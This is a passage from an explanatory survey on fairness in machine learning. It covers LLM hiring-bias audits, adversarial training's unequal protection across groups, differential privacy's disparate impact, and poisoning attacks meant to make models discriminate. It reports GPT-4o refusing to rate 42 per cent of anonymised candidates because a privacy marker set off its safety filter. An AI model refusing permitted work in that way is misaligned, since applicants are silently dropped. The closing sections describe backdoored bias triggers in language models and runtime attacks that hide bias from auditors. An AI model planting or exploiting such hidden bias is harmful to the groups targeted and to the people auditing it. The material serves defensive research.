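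Roy and colleagues also describe a large experiment from 2025 in which language models gave higher scores to female-associated names but lower scores to Black men with comparable qualifications. The average gap between Black and white candidates can still be small in such a case, because an advantage for Black women can cancel a disadvantage for Black men. An audit therefore has to report results for combinations of race and sex, as well as for race and sex separately.

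*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed. Each model scored every match, and a candidate counted as selected if the score was at or above that model's median. The researchers calculated impact ratios from the candidates' self-reported race and sex. They compared the language models with Match Score, a model that their employer, the recruitment software company Eightfold, sells to score such matches.

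Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957. The language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, and eight of the nine failed the four-fifths rule. For groups defined by both race and sex, such as Asian women or Hispanic men, all nine failed, while Match Score's lowest ratio was 0.906. Match Score was also better at identifying successful candidates, ranking a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best language models.

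The two audits measured different things, so these results are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues', which look much better. Anzenberg and colleagues' lowest ratio for GPT-4o, 0.774, compared Native American candidates, of whom the model selected 59.3 per cent, with Asian candidates, of whom it selected 76.6 per cent. The model selected 68.5 per cent of white candidates and 65.9 per cent of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.96. The ratio of 0.774 has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true figure could be above 0.8.

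The models in this test never saw a name, so names cannot explain the gaps. The comparison cannot show whether the gaps reflect real differences in experience or other résumé details that correlate with race. The test also counted a candidate as a "success" if an employer had interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them, which favours Match Score because it learned from hiring records. If those employers were biased, a model could appear accurate by predicting their bias, just as the health-care algorithm predicted unequal spending. Match Score's even selection rates make this less likely for race, but the company selling the model also designed the test, so an outside audit would be better evidence.

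Two studies from 2026 looked beyond Western job markets. One of them, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names in turn. Five models rated the candidates from 1 to 10, following instructions in Japanese. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point in about every six comparisons. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference, and Llama 3.3 70B showed none that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

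Women hold only about 11 per cent of managerial positions in Japan, so the models were not simply copying the country's employers. The preference may have come from the same overcorrection that Gao and colleagues suspect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rewrote the résumés and rated them, which is a weakness of the study.

In India, Roy and colleagues put names associated with different races and ethnicities, and surnames associated with protected castes, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They found little or no bias in any of the four models they tested. Other Indian studies have had mixed results. One found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

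Some of these disagreements probably come from the tests themselves. When Roy and colleagues asked models to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice. They also cite a 2026 audit in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects being measured. If an audit always put the white-coded name first, a preference for the first résumé could look like a racial preference.

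### Instructions, deleted names and edited representations

Telling the model to ignore race and sex is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues added an instruction in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to guess gender from the name. Overall, the instruction made no meaningful difference. GPT-4o's preference for women fell only from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations, and Llama 3.3's rose slightly.

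Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the preference. But the software replaced each name with a marker for a private person, and GPT-4o then refused to rate 42 per cent of the candidates, apparently because the marker triggered its safety filter. An employer using both tools could have lost many applications without anyone deciding to reject them.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that models that seemed unbiased in simple tests could show bias when the prompt was more realistic, for example when it described the company and told the model to be highly selective. The bias favoured Black and female candidates. Instructions against discrimination did not reliably prevent it, so the researchers changed the models' internal calculations. Their method comes from *interpretability* research, which studies how neural networks represent information and use it to reach an answer.

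As a language model reads a résumé, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can feed it many résumés that differ only in the name, record these lists, and average them separately for white-coded and Black-coded names. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *d*, along which the model tends to represent race. If *h* is the list for a new résumé and *d* has length 1, then the product *h*·*d* measures how far *h* lies along that direction. The edit moves every résumé to the same point, *m*, halfway between the two groups:

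*h*′ = *h* + (*m* − *h*·*d*)*d*.

Suppose white-coded names average 3 along this direction and Black-coded names average 1, so *m* is 2. A résumé at 3.4 moves down by 1.4 and one at 0.7 moves up by 1.3, so the rest of the model gets 2 for both. Everything at right angles to *d* stays the same, including the candidate's qualifications if the method works well.

Unlike deleting names, this edit could also remove information about race that a model infers from a college or a club, if the model represents it along *d*. But a network may represent race in several ways, and information about qualifications may partly overlap with *d*, so researchers have to test an edited model for both remaining bias and lost accuracy. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. Employers who rent a commercial model over the internet don't have that access, so the model's developer would have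 to make the edit.

### What a name test leaves out

A paired audit gives both candidates the same qualifications, so it cannot detect a requirement that excludes one group more than another. If a model marks down every gap in employment, two résumés with the same gap get the same lower score, and the audit detects no difference. Among real applicants, the rule would work against people who had taken time off to recover from cancer or to raise children, and more of those raising children would be women. A paired audit is therefore closer to a test for disparate treatment, while impact ratios measure the disparity in a claim of disparate impact.

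Names are also only one of the signals a model can use. Anzenberg and colleagues describe a résumé-ranking model at Amazon, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A test that changed only the name would have missed this, and a filter that deleted names would not have prevented it. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research showing that hobbies and references to languages can bias a model even after software has removed the names. The Workday collective action concerns age, which a graduation date or a long work history usually signals more clearly than a name does.

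The audits also test a model by itself, but employers use it as part of a longer process. The employer chooses which features to turn on and what cut-off to set, and a recruiter may follow or ignore the score. Human review does not necessarily remove bias. Roy and colleagues cite a résumé-screening experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. An audit of the whole process would have to follow real applicants from submission to decision, and compare employers or periods with and without the software.

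When many employers use one vendor, a further problem arises that no single employer's audit would reveal. Suppose 100 employers judged an applicant independently and each gave him a 6.5 per cent chance of a callback, the base rate in the Boston and Chicago experiment. The chance of 100 rejections would be 0.935¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 800. If all 100 used software that underrated him for the same reason, a long run of rejections would be much more likely. The reason might be his age, but it might also be an unusual job title or a skill missing from his résumé.

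Mobley's rejections are therefore consistent with discrimination by shared software, but they can't establish it. Comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would provide much better evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained from it do not include applicants' ages and their expert did not analyse age.

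## Training against attacks and the groups it protects less

An employer can't tell from an overall pass rate whether its software disadvantages older applicants. Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide differences between groups too.

Suppose security testers attack a face recognition system using photographs of 1,000 people, 900 from one ethnic group and 100 from another. Under attack, the system still recognises 60 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one. Its robust accuracy is

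(900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 57 per cent.

The average is close to the majority's figure, although attacks succeed against 70 per cent of the minority. If attacks succeeded against the entire minority, the average would still be 54 per cent.

### Cats and cars

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, can create such gaps. The researchers trained the same kind of network with and without attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They used CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of photographs in each of its ten classes. The classes are kinds of animal and vehicle, not groups of people, so a gap between them is not discrimination. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

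| Class | Ordinary photographs, ordinary training | Ordinary photographs, adversarial training | Attacked photographs, ordinary training | Attacked photographs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Ordinary training left every class of image equally vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced the error rate under attack by 65.7 percentage points for cars but only 17.3 for cats. It also raised the error rate on ordinary photographs by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 for cats. For cats, this increase was larger than the reduction under attack.

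On ordinary photographs, the gap in error rates between cats and cars tripled from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates shrank slightly, but it was about six to one under both kinds of training. The gap in protection is harder to dispute because it did not exist before.

An attacked photograph can produce an error for two reasons. The network may get the photograph wrong even without an attack, or it may get it right but with so little to spare that a small change reverses the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore split the error rate for each class:

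error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error.

*Boundary error* is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across its decision boundary. Adding it to ordinary error, the share misclassified without an attack, gives the total error under attack. This total is 82.7% for cats (34.8% ordinary and 47.9% boundary) and 34.3% for cars (6.1% ordinary and 28.2% boundary). Ordinary error accounts for 28.7 points of the 48.4-point difference between cats and cars, and boundary error accounts for the other 19.7.

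### Why the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues used a simplified case to show how training against attacks can favour an easy class. In a one-dimensional version of that case, two equally common classes differ in one measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class. The compact class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier sets a cut-off and assigns everything below it to the compact class.

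The cut-off with the fewest ordinary errors is about −0.34. If an attacker can move each value by up to 1, the most damaging move is always towards the other class, which in effect shifts the centres of the bell curves to −1 and +1. The best cut-off under attack is about +0.24.

| Error rate | Compact class | Spread-out class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary cut-off | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
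| No attack, robust cut-off | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Attack, ordinary cut-off | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Attack, robust cut-off | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The robust cut-off reduces the average error under attack, but the spread-out class does worse both with and without an attack. When the attacker pushes the classes together, more members of the compact class than of the spread-out class end up near the old cut-off. Moving the cut-off towards the spread-out class therefore corrects more errors in the compact class than it adds in the spread-out class.

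Xu and colleagues proved that the best linear boundary always moves this way for two such classes, provided the attack is too weak to push the classes' centres together. If both classes are equally spread out, the boundary stays in the middle and neither class gains while the other loses.

### Heavier weights and stronger practice attacks

The repair starts with an adversarially trained network and measures each class's ordinary and boundary error on a separate set of photographs. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set limit, such as 5 points, training gives that error more weight. The program then retrains the network and repeats the process.

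Raising the weight on boundary error for deer reduced that error but increased ordinary error for deer. Training on stronger attacks against deer reduced boundary error without increasing ordinary error, so the researchers combined the two methods.

On CIFAR-10, the combination cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7 to 69.5 per cent, and its ordinary error from 33.8 to 26.8 per cent. (The paper gives slightly different figures for the worst class in different places.) The average error under attack also fell, from 56.4 to 52.7 per cent, but the average ordinary error rose from 15.5 to 17.0 per cent. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, all four error rates fell. Protecting the worst class therefore need not harm the others much, though a large gap remained between them. Other researchers proposed more fixes, including the method in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance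 Adversarial Training* (2022), but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still judged the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory.

### Distance from the boundary by race and sex

Xu and colleagues warned that a face recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but they did not test one. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured differences between groups of people. For each group, they calculated the share of photographs that a network classifies correctly and that lie further than a distance τ from its decision boundary. This share is the group's ordinary accuracy when τ is zero, and its robust accuracy when τ is the largest change an attacker can make.

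Equally accurate models can differ on this measure. In one of their illustrations, two classifiers classify every point correctly. An attacker could change the first classifier's results for 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, and the second's for 30 per cent of each group.

Nobody can calculate the exact distance to the boundary for a deep network, so the researchers estimated an upper and a lower bound. A successful attack gives the upper bound, because the boundary is no further away than the change the attack made. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture, gives the lower bound, though for the smoothed classifier rather than the original network.

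They applied these methods to networks that guessed people's age group from UTKFace, a collection of about 23,700 photographs labelled by age, sex and race. They called guessing age from a face a flawed task and used it only to demonstrate the measurement. According to the smoothing estimates, photographs labelled "Black" were less robust than the rest in every network, and those labelled "Asian" were more robust. Results for some age groups varied between networks. In another collection, Adience, robustness hardly differed between women and men.

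The study shows that groups can be unequally exposed to attacks before anyone adds a defence. It does not show that adversarial training causes racial gaps, because these networks had ordinary training. Networks pretrained on general photographs already had some of these gaps after one pass through the face images, which suggests that a developer can inherit them from a ready-made model. The gaps shrank when the training objective included a penalty for unequal distances.

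### A fairness budget for income predictions

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) directly compares models' results for men and women before and after adversarial training. The models predicted whether each of 45,222 people in Adult, a standard set of old US census records, earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models. The attacker could change six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, but not categories such as occupation.

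Rivas and Frank trained a linear model and a small neural network, three times each. Most people in the records earn less than $50,000, so the researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy for high earners and accuracy for everyone else.

| Model and training | Men, no attack | Women, no attack | Men, attacked | Women, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary | 75.8% | 73.8% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
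| Linear, adversarial | 73.8% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 77.4% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| Neural network, adversarial | 76.7% | 76.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

With the linear model, women lost 4.7 points without an attack and gained 3.8 under attack, while men lost 2.0 and gained 9.9. This resembles the result for cats and cars, but men had been more vulnerable to attack before this training. Attacks on the ordinary neural network reversed 24.2 per cent of its correct predictions for men and 8.6 per cent for women. Adversarial training lowered these figures to 4.2 and 1.6 per cent and made balanced accuracy under attack almost equal for the two groups. The figures for women varied by about 2 points between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

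Adversarial training hardly changed how often the models predicted a high income for each sex. Without an attack, the gap between men and women stayed at 18 to 19 points. Rivas and Frank therefore added a limit, the *fairness budget*:

(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ,

where τ is now the size of the budget. A budget of 0.015 allows the averages to differ by about 12 percentage points, because 0.12² is roughly 0.015. Training looks for the model that best withstands attacks within this limit. The limit applies to probabilities, so it does not guarantee a particular gap in the final yes-or-no predictions.

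Rivas and Frank repeated the training with five budgets to trace what they call a *frontier*, which shows how much balanced accuracy remains as the gap in high-income predictions narrows. They do not claim that these are the best possible trade-offs. The table gives results for three of the budgets under the strongest attack. The prediction gap is the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the share of women. The opportunity gap is the same difference among actual high earners, which is the comparison equal opportunity requires.

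| Model and budget | Balanced accuracy | Prediction gap (points) | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no budget | 71.9% | 19.2 | +16.1 |
| Linear, 0.025 | 70.7% | 15.4 | +9.8 |
| Linear, 0.015 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Linear, 0.005 | 59.0% | 0.3 | −19.9 |
| Neural network, no budget | 74.2% | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| Neural network, 0.025 | 73.1% | 14.8 | +1.8 |
| Neural network, 0.015 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |
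| Neural network, 0.005 | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 |

With a budget of 0.015, the prediction gap is about half as large as with adversarial training alone. Both models still do better under attack than ordinarily trained models. With the tightest budget, the linear model has almost no prediction gap, but its balanced accuracy under attack is 5 points below that of the undefended linear model.

Tighter budgets also reverse the opportunity gap, so that the models overlook more high-earning men than high-earning women. If *e* is the original gap in men's favour, the reversal happens exactly when

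change in women's rate − change in men's rate > *e*.

For the linear model without an attack, *e* was 17.3 points. With a budget of 0.015, the share of high-earning women it identified rose by 4.5 points and the share of high-earning men it identified fell by 15.8. The gap became 3 points in women's favour, mostly because the model identified fewer of the high-earning men. The budget at which the gap reversed varied between runs, and in 6 of 24 series of budgets it never reversed.

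Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates here, as it did in the COMPAS dispute, because more of the men in these records have high incomes. Rivas and Frank's theorem shows how severe this conflict can be, even when both groups have the same base rate. Suppose half of each group are high earners, and a model selects all the high earners in one group and all the low earners in the other. It selects half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, but the opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

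### A tendency that depends on the data

Rivas and Frank's theorem concerns two measures of fairness and does not prove that robustness conflicts with either. Their experiment can't show whether defending a model makes fairness harder to achieve, because they did not train a model with a fairness budget but without attacks. However, they cite a 2021 study by Korn Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training increased unfairness on the same records, as measured by differences in error rates.

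Xu and colleagues proved a conflict only for linear classifiers and data that follow bell curves of unequal width. For photographs of objects, the uneven effect is a well-supported tendency. They also observed it in another image collection, in a larger network, under a different limit on the attacker and with randomized smoothing. For groups of people, there is less evidence, and the direction and size of the gap depend on the data, the model and the measure. By contrast, the COMPAS theorems apply to any imperfect score whenever base rates differ.

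### Privacy and rare records

Uneven costs also arise in a defence against attackers who want to learn about the people in the training data. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. For every possible set of results,

probability with the record ≤ e*ᵏ* × probability without it + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number *k* is the *privacy budget*, which researchers usually write as ε, and δ is a tiny allowance such as one in a million. A smaller *k* means more privacy.

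The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee limits how much each record can change the network. Normally, a record that the network gets badly wrong has a long gradient and changes the network's parameters a lot. Private training shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length to that maximum, a step called *clipping*, and then adds random noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested how private training affects the recognition of handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network got 97 per cent of 8s and 99 per cent of 2s right. With private training, accuracy fell to 77 per cent for 8s but only to 98 per cent for 2s. The privacy guarantee was loose, because a *k* of 6.23 lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of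 about 500.

Each batch of 256 digits contained only two or three 8s, so the network needed to learn a lot from each. The average gradient for 8s stayed above 100 in length, and clipping reduced it to 1. The noise could then outweigh the few 8s in a batch, but not the roughly 28 examples of each common digit. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93 per cent, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them.

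They found the same pattern with people. Private training reduced the accuracy of a network that classified faces by sex more for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training examples. A network that judged whether tweets were positive or negative also lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples.

Later research confirmed the effect but found exceptions. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reported that private training widened the accuracy gap on four of six datasets. An earlier study had suggested that choosing training settings specifically for the private model could prevent this. Demelius and colleagues found that doing so narrowed the gap on three datasets but made no significant difference on the other three. A dataset with no wider gap in accuracy could still have a wider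 gap in another measure of performance.

Rarity is not the only cause. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) privately trained programs that generate faces, then tested how well classifiers could learn traits from the images. Across two datasets and two privacy levels, rarer groups lost significantly more in only one of the four comparisons. In the same dataset at the stricter level, the classifiers did little better than guessing, so no group had much left to lose. Some common traits, such as smiling, also had large losses. The researchers suggest that noise may more easily obscure a trait visible in only a small part of the face.

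### The worst input and the worst group

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst change to each input, while *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, prepares it for the worst-off group. Both methods minimise a maximum penalty. As before, *L* is the penalty, θ the model's adjustable numbers, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and *S* the set of changes δ that an attacker may make.

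| Adversarial training | Group DRO |
|---|---|
| minimise over θ: the average over all (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ] | minimise over θ: the maximum over groups *g* of [ the average over (*x*, *y*) in *g* of *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) ] |

The word "distributionally" refers to the mix of groups. Suppose the average penalty is 0.4 for the majority and 1.2 for the minority. The overall average is 0.48 with nine majority members for every minority member, 0.8 with equal numbers, and 1.2 with only minority members. No mix can have an average above the worst group's penalty, so minimising that penalty limits the average for every possible mix. In practice, training keeps adding weight to whichever group currently has the highest penalty, much as Xu and colleagues did with classes.

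Adversarial training lets the attacker change every input but keeps the mix of groups fixed, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data counts for a tenth of the average. Group DRO protects against any change in the mix but does not alter the inputs, so it does not defend against altered pictures. In the table, a developer must choose between three hypothetical models for the population of 900 and 100 people.

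| Model | Ordinary accuracy, majority / minority | Robust accuracy, majority / minority | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 70% | 60% / 30% | 57% |
| B | 80% / 75% | 55% / 50% | 54.5% |
| C | 85% / 82% | 0% / 0% | 0% |

If accuracy stands in for the penalty, adversarial training favours A, which has the highest average under attack. Group DRO favours C, whose worst-off group has the highest ordinary accuracy. A developer who wants to protect both groups from attack would choose B, and needs an objective with both maximums:

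minimise over θ: the maximum over *g* of { the average over (*x*, *y*) in *g* of [ the maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ] }.

Unlike a parity budget, this formula does not reward making predictions worse for the better-off group, because that would not help the worst-off one. But it does not require equality, so a large gap can remain if one group is harder to classify. It also protects only the groups that the developer lists and can identify in the training data.

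Collecting that information may raise privacy concerns, and the extra weight on a small group works against differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the usual methods of giving rare records more influence can't be combined directly with private training, because the privacy guarantee depends on a strict limit to each record's influence. A developer who wanted robustness, fairness and privacy together would have to give a small group's records enough weight to protect the group without exceeding that limit.

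## Poisoned training data that makes a model discriminate

Giving a small group's records more weight also gives more weight to any false records among them. Someone who wants a model to discriminate can exploit this by adding records to its training data, as the competitor's employee did by inventing loan defaults from one postcode. Researchers first studied data poisoning as a way to make models less accurate for everyone. Since 2020, some have studied attacks meant to concentrate the errors on one group.

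In the usual threat model, the attacker can add training records but cannot change the genuine ones or the training program. The attacker wants to widen the gap between two groups on a fairness measure while keeping overall accuracy high enough that the owner still uses the model. A well-informed attacker has the genuine records and knows what kind of model the owner will train. Others have only similar records and must develop the attack on a substitute model.

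### What an accuracy check misses

Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 past applicants, 1,000 of them from one minority group. The table shows how many of those 1,000 the model would approve before and after an attack.

| Members of the minority group | Original model approves | Poisoned model approves |
|---|---|---|
| 600 who repaid | 480 | 300 |
| 400 who defaulted | 120 | 60 |

A reliable borrower from this group now has a 50 per cent chance of getting a loan, down from 80 per cent. But the model's errors in the group rise only from 240 to 360, because it also refuses more people who would have defaulted. Among 10,000 applicants, those 120 extra errors lower accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. If accuracy fell that much after a routine retraining, the bank would probably blame the economy.

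As with robust accuracy, the smaller the group, the less its results affect the overall average. The bank can detect the attack by comparing approval and error rates by group, provided it knows who belongs to the group and has test data that the attacker has not touched.

### The first attacks on fairness measures

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes the attack as one optimisation inside another. Training, the inner optimisation, finds the model that best fits the records, and the attacker looks for records that will make that model treat two groups as differently as possible.

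They tested this on artificial datasets of 2,000 people and on 6,167 defendants from the COMPAS data. They measured the gap between groups in favourable predictions (demographic parity) and the average of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The attack widened both gaps, while accuracy fell only moderately. An ordinary poisoning attack, aimed at accuracy, affected fairness much less.

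Attackers who had only similar data and a substitute model could also widen the gaps in the COMPAS experiment. But once the poisoned records exceeded about 20 per cent, the attackers' results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply enough to reveal the attack.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) used COMPAS, a dataset on credit risk in Germany, and a dataset on whether people had ever taken cocaine. The protected trait was sex, and the attacker could add at most one false record for each genuine one. The "anchoring" attack adds false records that resemble real people from the same group but have the opposite outcome. The "influence" attack searches for records that increase both the model's errors and the statistical link between a person's group and their score.

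Both attacks widened the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the influence attack had the largest effect. The researchers kept the false records within the limits set by filters for unusual data. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) describe one such filter in a reproduction of the study. It removes any record too far from the average for its outcome, but a false record that closely resembles a real applicant's can pass.

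The two 2020 papers plot the changes in fairness without tabulating them, and Mehrabi and colleagues' results were hard to check. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce them from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the original code. They eventually found support for three of the paper's five main claims. Nalmpantis and colleagues confirmed most of the claims and published a long list of corrections. The basic finding that poisoning can widen these gaps is therefore better supported than the details.

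### Poisoning models trained to be fair

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that a fairness constraint can make a model easier to poison. Their attacker mainly wants to lower the model's accuracy. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker can't change any labels and can only choose which real records to add to the training data, as a biased loan officer might when deciding which files to pass on.

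The table gives their COMPAS results when the attacker added one record for every ten clean ones. The fairness gap is the difference between two racial groups in false positive rate or in false negative rate, whichever is larger. Training had to keep the gap on the training data within a limit, and the researchers then measured the gap on clean test data.

| Limit on the gap during training (points) | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Test gap, no attack (points) | Test gap, attacked (points) |
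|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 | 26 |
| 10 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 | 29 |
| 1 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 | 37 |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 7 | 53 |

As the limit tightened, accuracy under attack fell and the gap on test data widened. The model in the last row had equal error rates on its poisoned training data, so it would have passed a fairness check on those records.

Chang and colleagues attribute this to which subgroup the poisoned records fall into. Most belonged to the smaller racial group and had the rarer outcome. Only about 152 of the 2,111 clean training records (7.2 per cent) were of this kind, and the attacker added about 211 records. If all 211 were of this kind, they would make up 9 per cent of the training data but 58 per cent of that subgroup.

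Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all records, so it can largely ignore the 9 per cent. A fairness constraint compares error rates between groups, and here the attacker controls most of the records used to calculate one of those rates. If the model gets all 211 added records and a tenth of the 152 genuine ones wrong, its error rate for the subgroup is 62 per cent. To equalise the error rates, the model must either learn the misleading records or make more mistakes on the larger group.

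The experiments fit this explanation. Unconstrained models got almost none of the poisoned records right, while models with a limit of 1 point got about 20 per cent right. That figure rose to about 40 per cent when the attacker added twice as many poisoned records. The attack also reduced accuracy more for the larger group than for the smaller one in the constrained models, but the reverse was true in the unconstrained model.

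The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers removed the 40 per cent of COMPAS records that were hardest to predict, which is why accuracy starts near 94 per cent instead of the usual two-thirds. They then let the attacker choose from those hard records, so the attacker's data were much less typical than the data used for testing. But adding hard records at random did far less damage, so the damage clearly depended on which records the attacker chose.

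On the Adult census records, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points without a fairness constraint and by 2.6 points with a limit of 0. All the models were logistic regressions, a simple type of linear model. Chang and colleagues suspect that fairness and resistance to poisoning fundamentally conflict, but did not prove it.

### Models that decide by group alone

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, defined the worst case as a model that gives every member of one group the favourable prediction and every member of the other the unfavourable one, so that the gaps in demographic parity and error rates both reach 100 percentage points. They proved that an attacker with an unlimited number of poisoned records can always force this result on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each input as separate evidence.

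For a limited number of records, they gave each candidate set of poisoned data a score:

change in unfairness + α × change in accuracy + β × any fall in accuracy.

Each change is a proportion of the clean model's value, and a fall counts as negative. With α and β both at 0.5, as in their main tests, a 10 per cent fall in accuracy cancels a 10 per cent rise in unfairness. This favours drastic attacks. If the fairness gap grows from 20 to 80 points, unfairness rises by 300 per cent, whereas a fall in accuracy from 70 to 50 per cent is a loss of only 29 per cent.

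Chan and Tong tested four types of model on the three datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues used, again with sex as the protected trait. They compared their attack with two versions of the anchoring attack. The table shows the COMPAS results, in percentage points, for their attack and the anchoring version chosen to give the most unfairness. The attacker added one record for every genuine one.

| Model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: error-rate gap | New attack: accuracy | New attack: error-rate gap |
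|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −6.5 | +37.3 | −41.9 | +77.5 |
| Logistic regression | −13.4 | +66.5 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −1.7 | −3.6 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.5 | +5.3 | −4.4 | +15.9 |

The new attack produced more unfairness than the anchoring attacks in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and reached the maximum error-rate gap in four of them. It also worked on decision trees, which the anchoring attack had barely affected. But in most cases accuracy fell by 20 points or more, which any routine check would reveal. These results, with half the training data poisoned, don't support Chan and Tong's description of their attack as stealthy or their claim that it needs only "a small fraction" of poisoned data. With smaller amounts of poisoned data, their attack was generally still stronger than the earlier ones.

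The models received each person's sex as an input, which made it easy for them to decide by sex alone. The study did not test how well the attack works on models without that input, which would have to rely on proxies for sex. Chan and Tong also did not test any defences, though they recommend that owners monitor fairness measures.

### A defence for shared training

Several banks can train a model together without showing each other their customers' records. Each bank trains a model on its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the models. A dishonest bank can send a model that is accurate but discriminatory, and a server that checks only accuracy will accept it.

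Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, proposed giving less influence to participants with less fair models. If *F* is a participant's equal-opportunity gap, from 0 to 1, its weight is

(η − *F*) / (the sum of η − *F* over all participants),

where η is a setting slightly above 1. Suppose three banks have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22. With η at 1.01, the unfair bank gets 9 per cent of the total weight instead of a third. No bank's weight falls to zero, so customers who appear in only one bank's records still count.

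In tests on Taiwanese credit data, the attacker's accuracy stayed within 4 points of a normal participant's. The method cut this attacker's weight by 41 to 54 per cent compared with a control that ignored the size of each participant's dataset. But each bank calculates and reports its own *F*, and the method assumes that even the attacker does so honestly. An attacker willing to send a discriminatory model would presumably also lie about its fairness. Trivedi and colleagues leave verifying the calculation to future methods. Their method also gives no protection when the honest banks' models are already unfair.

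### Attacks on images, language models and running systems

Researchers have extended this work from tables of records to images and language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) studied whether false labels on chest X-rays could make a model miss pneumonia more often in one group of patients, such as children, without changing its overall performance. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25 per cent of the data, were enough to bias a language model. That bias was mostly covert advertising, so the result shows how little data an attack may need but is not direct evidence about discrimination.

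A planted bias can also stay hidden until a particular word or topic appears, so a fairness test that never includes the trigger would miss it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied such biases in more than 1,000 experiments where the attacker controlled the whole training process, and found them difficult to remove.

Checking the training data and the stored model may not be enough to detect discrimination. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) describes an attack that changes a language model's internal calculations while it is answering, without altering the stored model. The attack shifted answers about demographic groups by up to 37 percentage points. An operator may also try to make a biased model look fair, so auditors need to test the system that the public uses.

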